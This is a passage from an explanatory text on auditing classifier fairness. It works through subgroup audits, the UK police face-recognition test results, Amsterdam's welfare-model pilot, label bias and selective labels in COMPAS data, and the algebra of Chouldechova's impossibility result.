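An auditor who compares Black people with white people, or men with women, can find no gap and certify predictive equality for a classifier that flags every innocent Black man. Kearns and colleagues, who call this criterion "equal opportunity", found that milder versions of the pattern can arise unintentionally when standard machine learning methods are applied to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often balanced each attribute separately but left substantial disparities between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

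Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation among that many subgroups is as hard as finding a good rule of a given form when no such rule fits the data perfectly, a known problem in learning theory. No fast method can be expected to work on every dataset. But the proof can also lead to a practical approach, because ordinary regression often solves such problems well enough. The auditor trains a second model to predict, from the protected attributes alone, who gets wrongly flagged. If the model succeeds, its predictions identify a subgroup with a high false positive rate.

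The test has to limit which subgroups count. The people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%, so no imperfect classifier could pass a test of every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues test only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, and they give less weight to smaller ones. For most audits, it is probably enough to list the plausible combinations of attributes beforehand and make sure each group contains enough people.

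### The UK test of police face recognition

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV, phones and social media. An officer submits an image, called a probe, and the software searches about 19 million custody photographs for similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software, police run around 25,000 searches a month. A trained user and then an investigator must check each possible match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

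The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and published it on 4 December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory's report, explains that the probe photographs showed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them police custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The researchers therefore knew the correct answer to every search, an advantage that audits of reoffending or fraud lack.

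The "event" here is that the person in the probe is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a face scoring above the threshold. The laboratory measured this rate at five thresholds.

| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
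| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
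| *Gap, Black minus white* | 39.4 points | 21.3 points | 5.5 points | 0.6 points | 0 |
| *Ratio, Black to white* | 4.4 | 9.9 | about 140 | – | – |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Black men had a lower rate than Asian volunteers of either sex. Women as a whole had a higher rate than men, 3.8% against 1.5%, almost entirely because of the high rate among Black women. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate also varied with age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41.

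The gap and the ratio in the last two rows move in opposite directions, so neither can replace the two error rates themselves. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap between Black and white volunteers from 39 points to under 6, while the ratio rises about thirtyfold. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think the system had become much less fair, even though the change prevented far more false matches for Black people than for white people. Almost all the remaining errors involve minorities, which someone could miss by looking only at the gap. At 0.75 the gap is 21 points, the same as ProPublica found for COMPAS, but the COMPAS ratio was only 1.9.

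Ratios of very small rates are also unstable. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio is 9.9% divided by 0.1%. Because a figure rounded to 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, the ratio could be anywhere between about 66 and 200. The rate for all white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 points. The standard error would equal the rate if a single volunteer's photographs had caused every false match, and one more such volunteer might have halved the ratio. The difference between the rates is much more certain. Between white volunteers and the others, it had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests.

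The precision of these rates depends more on the number of volunteers, 401, than on the number of searches, because different pictures of one person tend to produce the same error. Treating all 3,914 searches as independent would give the overall false positive rate of 2.7% a standard error of 0.26 points, but the laboratory reports 0.5. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the margin of error for their rate of 9.9% is about 5 points either way.

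One of the laboratory's definitions calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is rather generous when the numbers are so small. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no significant differences, although the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. A test with 60 Black women could easily miss a real difference of that size. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the groups still differed in how often the software found volunteers who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

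All these rates classify errors by the demographic group of the person in the probe, but a false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes back. The two usually belong to the same group, but not always. The laboratory therefore also estimated which groups the top wrong matches would come from if the probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these wrong matches, though they account for about 1% of the arrests in its data. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias. That may be true of the totals, but a ninefold overrepresentation of Black women is hard to explain by the mix.

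### Which threshold the police use

Outsiders cannot carry out the first step of an audit here, which is to fix the threshold at the one in real use, because neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council would tell Wilding and Boffey the current setting. The Home Office does say that, at the police's setting, the chance of finding someone who is in the database is over 99%. In the laboratory's results that rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police probably use a threshold close to 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large. This fits poorly with the Home Office's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test one, which gives each search more chances of a false match.

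The police had already tried a higher threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered an increase that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The increase had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but nobody has published how many. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of the true matches, but the test photographs were mostly clear, and real probes vary much more in quality. A senior officer quoted by DESIblitz defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public and said checks by trained staff guarded against the bias.

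When it published the test, the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm. The laboratory had found settings at which the replacement showed no significant demographic differences. The police reissued their training, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The deputy commissioner of the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before.

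In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether they would have to keep the new one to the settings without significant bias. It also asked how many people had been arrested after a mistaken match. The policing minister, answering a separate question that month, said that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. She added in the same answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) page, that police would test the new system "in the coming months".

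The inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists several failures in the human checks the police had relied on. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough other evidence. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

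### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before and during use, and the two tests gave opposite results. In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This is easier to measure than the false positive rate because it can be done without investigating the applicants the model didn't flag.

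By the city's measure, the original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city reweighted the cases in the training data, the difference almost disappeared. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

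From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, and this time a flag led to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the disparities had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The threshold was part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The threshold of 0.56 suited the training data but was too low for the actual recipients, so the model flagged too many people in every group. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the threshold would easily have fixed this, but it would not obviously have fixed the reversal between groups, which still has no clear explanation. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, and anyone can calculate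 a margin of error for the 22% from the public counts for each group.

The audit also had gaps. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases when it reran the analysis, so it is hard to confirm which applications the model had never seen. The city had corrected only for nationality, and that correction increased the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which was already higher for the parents. The counts it gave to Lighthouse Reports cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't be used to check how the model treated non-Dutch women, for example.

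The city had wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them. During the pilot, the number of investigations went up, and the share that found a problem was almost the same as it had been without the model. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

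## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

The laboratory that tested the police's face recognition software knew who was in every photograph, but an auditor of a reoffending score has to rely on criminal records. Some people reoffend without being arrested, so their records are wrong. Others are in jail when they might have reoffended, so nobody learns what they would have done if free. A larger sample fixes neither problem, because it reduces only random error.

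### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend. In both groups a classifier flags 70% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else. The police catch every reoffender in the heavily policed group but only 80% in the lightly policed one, and they catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders at the same rate. The 100 reoffenders they miss are recorded as not having reoffended, including 70 whom the classifier flagged.

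| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged among them | 350 | 280 |
| Recorded non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| Flagged among them | 100 | 170 |
| Measured TPR | 70% | 70% |
| Measured FPR | 20% | 28.3% |
| Measured PPV | 78% | 62% |

An auditor would conclude that the classifier violates predictive equality and predictive parity, though it satisfies both. The measured FPR mixes two kinds of people:

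measured FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × true TPR

Here h is the share of recorded non-reoffenders who did reoffend, 100 out of 600. The measured TPR matches the true TPR only because the police in this example catch reoffenders regardless of score. If all 100 missed reoffenders had been unflagged, the measured TPR would be 87.5% and the measured FPR 16.7%. If all 100 had been flagged, the figures would be 62.5% and 33.3%.

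Lighter policing makes a group's measured FPR too high. If police in Broward County were less likely to catch white reoffenders, the true FPR gap between Black and white defendants could be wider than ProPublica found.

Chouldechova raised the problem in her own paper. She cited FBI figures showing that the police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warned that fairness findings may mislead if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. (These figures count crimes. Someone who commits several has several chances of being caught, so the share of reoffenders who escape arrest is probably smaller than they suggest.)

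Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that arrests are an imperfect measure, but they think the concern is smaller for serious crime. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who noted that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches the mix in victims' reports and in surveys where people admit their own offences. This evidence supports Corbett-Davies and colleagues' analysis, which uses violent crime as the outcome, more than it supports ProPublica's main error rates, which are based on almost any new arrest.

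Even for violent crime, a matching racial mix does not show that all offenders are equally likely to be arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 American states, each with one victim and one offender. Within states, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into the less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. When the researchers used regression to isolate the effect of race, even its direction depended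 on which crimes they included.

Florida was not among the 16 states, but if Broward County followed this pattern, the violent reoffenders missing from its records would be disproportionately Black, and the measured FPR gap for violent crime might be too wide. For drug crime, the error seems to run in the opposite direction. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, though Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the error runs in the same direction for every offence.

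### How much label error would overturn a finding

Nobody can count the hidden reoffenders, so Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova ask how many there would have to be to change a conclusion. In their main analysis, they assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the record is complete for Black defendants, which would make all the hidden reoffenders white. The unknowns are how many there are and how many of them COMPAS flagged.

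In one of their scenarios, Black and white defendants really reoffend at the same rate. In ProPublica's counts, this would mean that 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended. The range in the last column runs between the case where COMPAS flagged all 296 and the case where it flagged none of them.

| | Black defendants, as recorded | White defendants, as recorded | White, if COMPAS flagged hidden and recorded reoffenders equally often | White, possible range |
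|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 77% | 59% to 94% |

White defendants would still have the lower FPR and the higher FNR in every case. This counts against a common reading of the COMPAS dispute, that the error rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates. Label error also cannot make both gaps look larger than they are, because the true FPR for white defendants is higher than measured only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and their true FNR is lower than measured only if it flagged more than 52%.

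The evidence for calibration is more fragile. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often. It would fail if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without it being recorded. That is the worst case, but even if no more than 10% of the white reoffenders at any score went unrecorded, 30 would be enough to make it fail.

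Label error can also make an unbiased score look biased. The same authors built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The discrepancy would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had reoffended without being caught. Adjusting the score to match arrests might therefore make it worse at predicting crime.

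These calculations depend on their assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces the bounds by computer under varying assumptions and warns that unrealistic ones can give a false sense of security. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tries to measure the bias directly by comparing Black and white people in the COMPAS data who are otherwise similar. It finds a gap of 12.4% to 19.0% in recorded reoffending, depending on the method, and calls this a strong indication of bias in arrests, though not conclusive proof. "Strong" seems a little generous, since any relevant difference missing from the data could produce the same gap.

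Wrong labels also damage models trained on them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training. This greatly changed the group's true positive rate and had a much larger effect on equal opportunity than giving the model fewer examples from the group. Even with weak label error, leaving the group out of the training data altogether was better than including it.

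A model that has learned the error is also a poor tool for finding it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a way to find biased labels without knowing the correct ones, by looking at where a model's output differs from the human labels. The method worked when the bias was moderate but less well when the bias was complete.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, back to 1983. This bias can distort estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a further test.

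In the invented group A of 2,000 people, the classifier flags 700 of the 1,000 who would reoffend if released and 200 of the 1,000 who would not, so the true FPR is 20%. Suppose judges detain half of the flagged people in each category and release everyone else. An auditor who drops the 450 detained people finds 100 false positives among the 900 remaining people who did not reoffend, an FPR of 11%. An auditor who keeps the detained people and records them as not reoffending finds 550 false positives among 1,350 people, an FPR of 41%.

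These two wrong answers are also the bounds that the data place on the FPR. Dropping the detained people gives the same FPR as assuming that all of them would have reoffended, and the other method assumes that none would have. If judges detained nobody in group B, an auditor who looked only at released people would find an FPR of 11% in group A and 20% in group B, even though the classifier treats the groups equally. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that statistical parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on outcomes.

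### Counterfactual equalized odds

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed measuring error rates against what would have happened without the intervention. Write Y⁰ for the outcome a person would have if the court released them, or if the school gave them no tutor. The counterfactual false positive rate in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, G = a),

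and the counterfactual false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, G = a). Counterfactual equalized odds holds when both rates are the same in every group.

The distinction matters even when every outcome is recorded, because a successful intervention changes the outcome. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Before the district adopts a prediction tool, tutors reach 60% of the minority students who need tutoring and 40% of the majority students who do. The tool satisfies ordinary equalized odds in the district's past data because, in each group, it flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed.

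Suppose tutoring always works. Then 60% of the minority students who would fail without help appear in the data as passing, and the tool flags only 10% of those students. It flags 80% of the other 40%, so it flags 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of all minority students in need, compared with 52% of majority students in need. If the district tutored only the students the tool flagged, it would reach fewer of the minority students in need than before, and more of the majority students in need.

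Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a person who was detained or tutored. Mishler and colleagues estimate it from similar people who had no intervention. If 30% of the released defendants with a certain record and score reoffend, a detained defendant with the same record and score counts as 0.3 of a reoffender and 0.7 of a non-reoffender. The authors also model each person's chance of detention and combine the two models so that small errors in both do less harm. The method needs three assumptions:

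- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the person received, and decisions about other people do not affect it. This fails if detaining one member of a gang changes what another member does.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of person has some chance of receiving no intervention. If a court always detains people charged with murder, there are no released murder defendants to learn from.
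- **Ignorability.** Among people who look the same in the data, the decision is unrelated to what they would do if released. This fails if judges respond to something relevant that the data leave out, such as a relative in court who offers the defendant a home.

Positivity is the easier of the last two assumptions to check. For calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the authors removed the roughly 20% of cases that were almost certain to lead to an investigation, so the results apply only to the remaining cases. Ignorability is harder because the data contain no outcomes for the detained people. The authors consider it plausible where the score largely determines the decision, but Broward's main bail judge said he was not relying on COMPAS.

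They also applied the method to 5,278 COMPAS cases, treating anyone who left jail within three days as released. The counterfactual FPR was 43% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants, and the counterfactual FNR was 30% and 53%. All four rates were within four points of the ordinary error rates that Flores and colleagues had found in the same number of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but the authors decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS. They could match people only on sex, age band, number of previous crimes and seriousness of the charge, and they call the three-day limit somewhat arbitrary. The outcome is still arrest, so the method does not account for people who reoffend without being arrested.

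Papers published in 2026 differ mainly in how much they assume. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) keeps a version of ignorability and extends the estimates to populations with no recorded outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) drops the assumption and tests whether any values of the missing outcomes consistent with the data would place an existing algorithm among those with the best available trade-offs between accuracy and statistical parity.

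*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest. For some of them, what happened doesn't reveal their chances of recovery, so the paper evaluates the model on these patients using experts' judgements of what would have happened otherwise. This could be the most practical approach where such experts exist, but any bias in their judgements would also bias the audit.

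### The fault in ProPublica's two-year file

ProPublica's data include too many reoffenders. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. Barenstein found that ProPublica had removed the later defendants who had not reoffended but kept those who had. As a result, the file of 7,214 people contains 998 reoffenders who should have been removed, almost a third of all the reoffenders in it. Without them, the overall base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

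| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The FPR does not change, because its denominator contains only people who did not reoffend. The FNR barely changes, because COMPAS had rated 62% of the extra reoffenders medium or high, against 63% of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, as does the result for equal rates of reoffending. In the corrected file, it takes 269 hidden white reoffenders to equalise those rates, and white defendants then have an FPR of at most 29% and an FNR of at least 34%.

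The correction weakens Northpointe's defence. In the corrected data, fewer than half of the flagged white defendants reoffended. The PPV gap between Black and white defendants grows from 3.8 percentage points, about equal to its margin of error, to 6.0 points, with a margin of 4.4. Predictive parity still roughly holds, but less well than the published figures suggested.

Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the fault when they reanalysed the data. Barenstein redrew charts from the papers by Chouldechova and by Corbett-Davies and colleagues with the corrected data, and found that the rates of reoffending fell but the patterns across groups remained similar. Researchers still seem to be using the faulty file. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests its method on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, and 47.1% of those in its main test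 population reoffend. That is close to the 47% Barenstein found for Black and white defendants before the correction, which lowered the rate to 38%.

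## Checking equal error rates against predictive parity: Chouldechova's result

A classifier that passes an audit of its error rates can still fail Northpointe's test, which requires a flag to be equally likely to be right in every group. COMPAS roughly passed that test but failed ProPublica's test of error rates. Chouldechova's proof explains why. When the predicted event is more common in one group than in another, a classifier with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates, apart from a few exceptions. The proof uses only the four cells of the confusion matrix and school algebra.

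### Deriving the identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The event happens to pN people, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them. So TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. The event does not happen to the other (1 − p)N people, and the classifier flags a share FPR of them. So FP = FPR × (1 − p)N.
3. The PPV is TP / (TP + FP), and 1 − PPV is FP / (TP + FP). Dividing 1 − PPV by the PPV cancels the shared denominator and leaves (1 − PPV)/PPV = FP/TP.
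4. Replace FP and TP with the expressions from steps 1 and 2. N cancels, leaving (1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FNR) × p].
5. Multiply both sides by (1 − FNR) × p/(1 − p):

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Group A in the invented example has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 78% and an FNR of 30%. The right-hand side is therefore 1 × 0.286 × 0.70, or 20%, which is the FPR in the original table.

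The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the event, 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. The identity is a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem, by which the odds that a flag is right equal the odds of the event times the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. It holds for any counts with at least one true positive and at least one person without the event, regardless of how the score works, whether it uses race, or whether anyone intended to discriminate.

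Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR. The last two factors are then the same in both, so any difference in the FPR must come from p/(1 − p), and the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. Group A's FPR must be 7/3, or about 2.33, times group B's.

### Three cases

Each row of this table holds two of the three rates equal across groups A and B and works out the third.

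| Equal in both groups | Group A: right and wrong flags | Group B: right and wrong flags | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 70%, FPR 20% | 700 and 200 | 420 and 280 | PPV: 77.8% and 60% |
| PPV 70%, TPR 70% | 700 and 300 | 420 and 180 | FPR: 30% and 12.9% |
| PPV 70%, FPR 15% | 350 and 150 | 490 and 210 | TPR: 35% and 81.7% |

Predictive parity can therefore coexist with equal opportunity or with predictive equality, but not with both at once. When it is combined with predictive equality, the classifier finds most of the cases in group B, where the event is rarer, and misses most of those in group A. Tuning the classifier cannot fix this, because equal PPVs and equal FPRs at these base rates require the TPR in group A to be 3/7 of the TPR in group B. Since the TPR in group B is at most 100%, the classifier must miss at least 57% of the cases in group A.

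The same factor of 7/3 turns up in every row. It is the ratio of the FPRs in one case and of the TPRs in another. With equal error rates, it is the ratio of the odds that a flag is right, 700 to 200 against 420 to 280. For any classifier,

(FPR in A / FPR in B) × (TPR in B / TPR in A) × (odds that a flag is right in A / same odds in B) = 7/3.

A designer can choose where to put the disparity, or spread it over all three ratios, but their product stays the same as long as the base rates do. The identity also doesn't show which error rates a real score can achieve. For example, a TPR of 81.7% at an FPR of 15% would take a much better predictor than COMPAS.

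*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* shows the effect of the base rate with a hypothetical parole board. Of 1,000 women, half fail on parole, and the algorithm misclassifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. The group of men has the same number of successes but twice as many failures, and both error rates are still 40%. Predictions of failure are wrong 40% of the time for women but 25% of the time for men, while predictions of success are wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% of the time for men. If the board retunes the algorithm to correctly identify 800 of the 1,000 men who fail instead of 600, predictions of success become equally reliable for both sexes, but the false negative rate for men falls to 20%, half the rate for women.

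### The exact exceptions

To find every exception, suppose that the TPR, FPR and PPV are all equal across two groups with different base rates. The identity can be written as

[p/(1 − p)] × TPR × (1 − PPV) = FPR × PPV.

The right-hand side is the same in both groups. The left-hand side multiplies two different odds by the same number, TPR × (1 − PPV), so that number must be zero. Either the PPV is 100%, which means there are no false positives, or the TPR is zero, which means every flag is wrong. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the result in this form. Nobody would want a classifier whose every flag is wrong, so two exceptions matter in practice: equal base rates, or no false positives in either group. (If a classifier flags nobody in a group, that group has no PPV to compare.)

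A classifier with no false positives can still be a poor one. Suppose groups A and B have 2,000 people each, and the classifier flags 500 of the 1,000 people in group A who have the event, 300 of the 600 in group B, and nobody else. The TPR is 50%, the FPR is zero and the PPV is 100% in both groups, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. Yet the classifier misses half the people who have the event, which means it misclassifies 25% of group A and 15% of group B.

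The police's face recognition software came close to this exception at the highest threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test. It produced no false positives, so the groups had equal FPRs and equal PPVs whatever their base rates. Predictions of reoffending are never this certain, but the conflict weakens as the FPR approaches zero. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% in both groups, the PPV would be 98.0% in group A and 95.5% in group B.

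Perfect prediction becomes necessary only with a further demand, that the false omission rate (FOR), the share of unflagged people who have the event, be equal too. The same algebra applied to unflagged people gives

FOR/(1 − FOR) = [p/(1 − p)] × FNR/(1 − FPR).

In the example just given, the false omission rate is 500 out of 1,500 in group A, or 33%, and 300 out of 1,700 in group B, or 18%. With no false positives, these rates can be equal only if there are no false negatives either. The only other solution is a classifier that is always wrong, flagging everyone who does not have the event and nobody who does.

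Many summaries misstate the exceptions to this result. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, name equal base rates and a perfect predictor as the only special cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same two exceptions for PPV, FPR and FNR. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) also gives them for predictive parity, and credits the theorem to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. That may explain the confusion, because those three researchers proved a separate theorem about calibrated scores in which perfect prediction is the exception. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* has better reason to name perfect prediction, because it requires predictions of success and of failure to be equally reliable across groups.

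A 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper states the identity only for a PPV strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes classifiers with no false positives and those with no true positives. Under that condition, a classifier can satisfy all three criteria only if base rates are equal. The 2017 version omits the condition. The difference matters most for tools that flag only near-certain cases, such as a benefits check that acts on documentary proof, because these can come close to satisfying all three criteria while missing many of the cases they are meant to find.

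### The identity in Broward County

Chouldechova applied the identity to the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file, with their recorded base rates of 51% and 39%. The factors, calculated from ProPublica's counts, are:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product, the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

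Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates "a direct consequence" of using a score with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. Some imbalance does follow, but the identity does not require one this large. If COMPAS had kept its PPVs but missed 48% of reoffenders in both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 33%, and the gap in FPRs would have been 9 percentage points instead of 21. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

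The identity also does not determine which group has the higher FPR or FNR. When everyone faces the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate usually has a higher FPR and a lower FNR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the PPVs are close, at 73% and 69%, but the FPRs are 27% and 9% and the FNRs are 28% and 53%. In the last of the three cases above, however, group A has both the higher base rate and the higher FNR.

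Other differences between the defendants account for only part of the FPR gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still about 1.7 times as high.

### Three ways to tune the classifier

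The base rates are outside a designer's control, at least in the short run, but the PPV and the error rates are not. Chouldechova describes three options, each of which gives up one kind of equality to obtain the other two:

- Keep the PPVs equal, equalise the FPRs, and let the FNRs differ.
- Keep the PPVs equal, equalise the FNRs, and let the FPRs differ.
- Equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ.

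She worked through the equal-PPV options by holding the results for white defendants fixed and asking what would have to change for Black defendants. The identity gives the missing number in each row:

| | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 59% | 23% | 48% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 63% | 45% | 28% |
| Black defendants, PPV and FPR matched | 59% | 23% | **68%** |
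| Black defendants, PPV and FNR matched | 59% | **38%** | 48% |
| Black defendants, FPR and FNR matched | **70%** | 23% | 48% |

Matching the PPV and the FPR would raise the FNR for Black defendants to about 0.7, which Chouldechova describes as a substantial drop in accuracy. In ProPublica's counts, the number of Black defendants flagged would fall from 2,174 to 1,030. The tool would make 384 fewer false positives but miss 760 more reoffenders, and its accuracy for Black defendants would fall from 64% to 54%.

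Raising the threshold for Black defendants would not produce this result. A higher threshold drops the flagged people with the lowest scores, who are the least likely to reoffend, so the PPV normally rises, but here it has to fall from 63% to 59%. The tool would have to stop flagging some of the people it had rated most likely to reoffend, and it is hard to see who would benefit from that.

Matching the PPV and the FNR is less drastic, but it still leaves a 15-point gap in the FPR and makes the tool miss many more Black reoffenders than before. Chouldechova objects that both equal-PPV options may reduce the disparity among one set of people while increasing it among another. With matched FPRs, for instance, the 20-point gap in FNRs reverses instead of closing.

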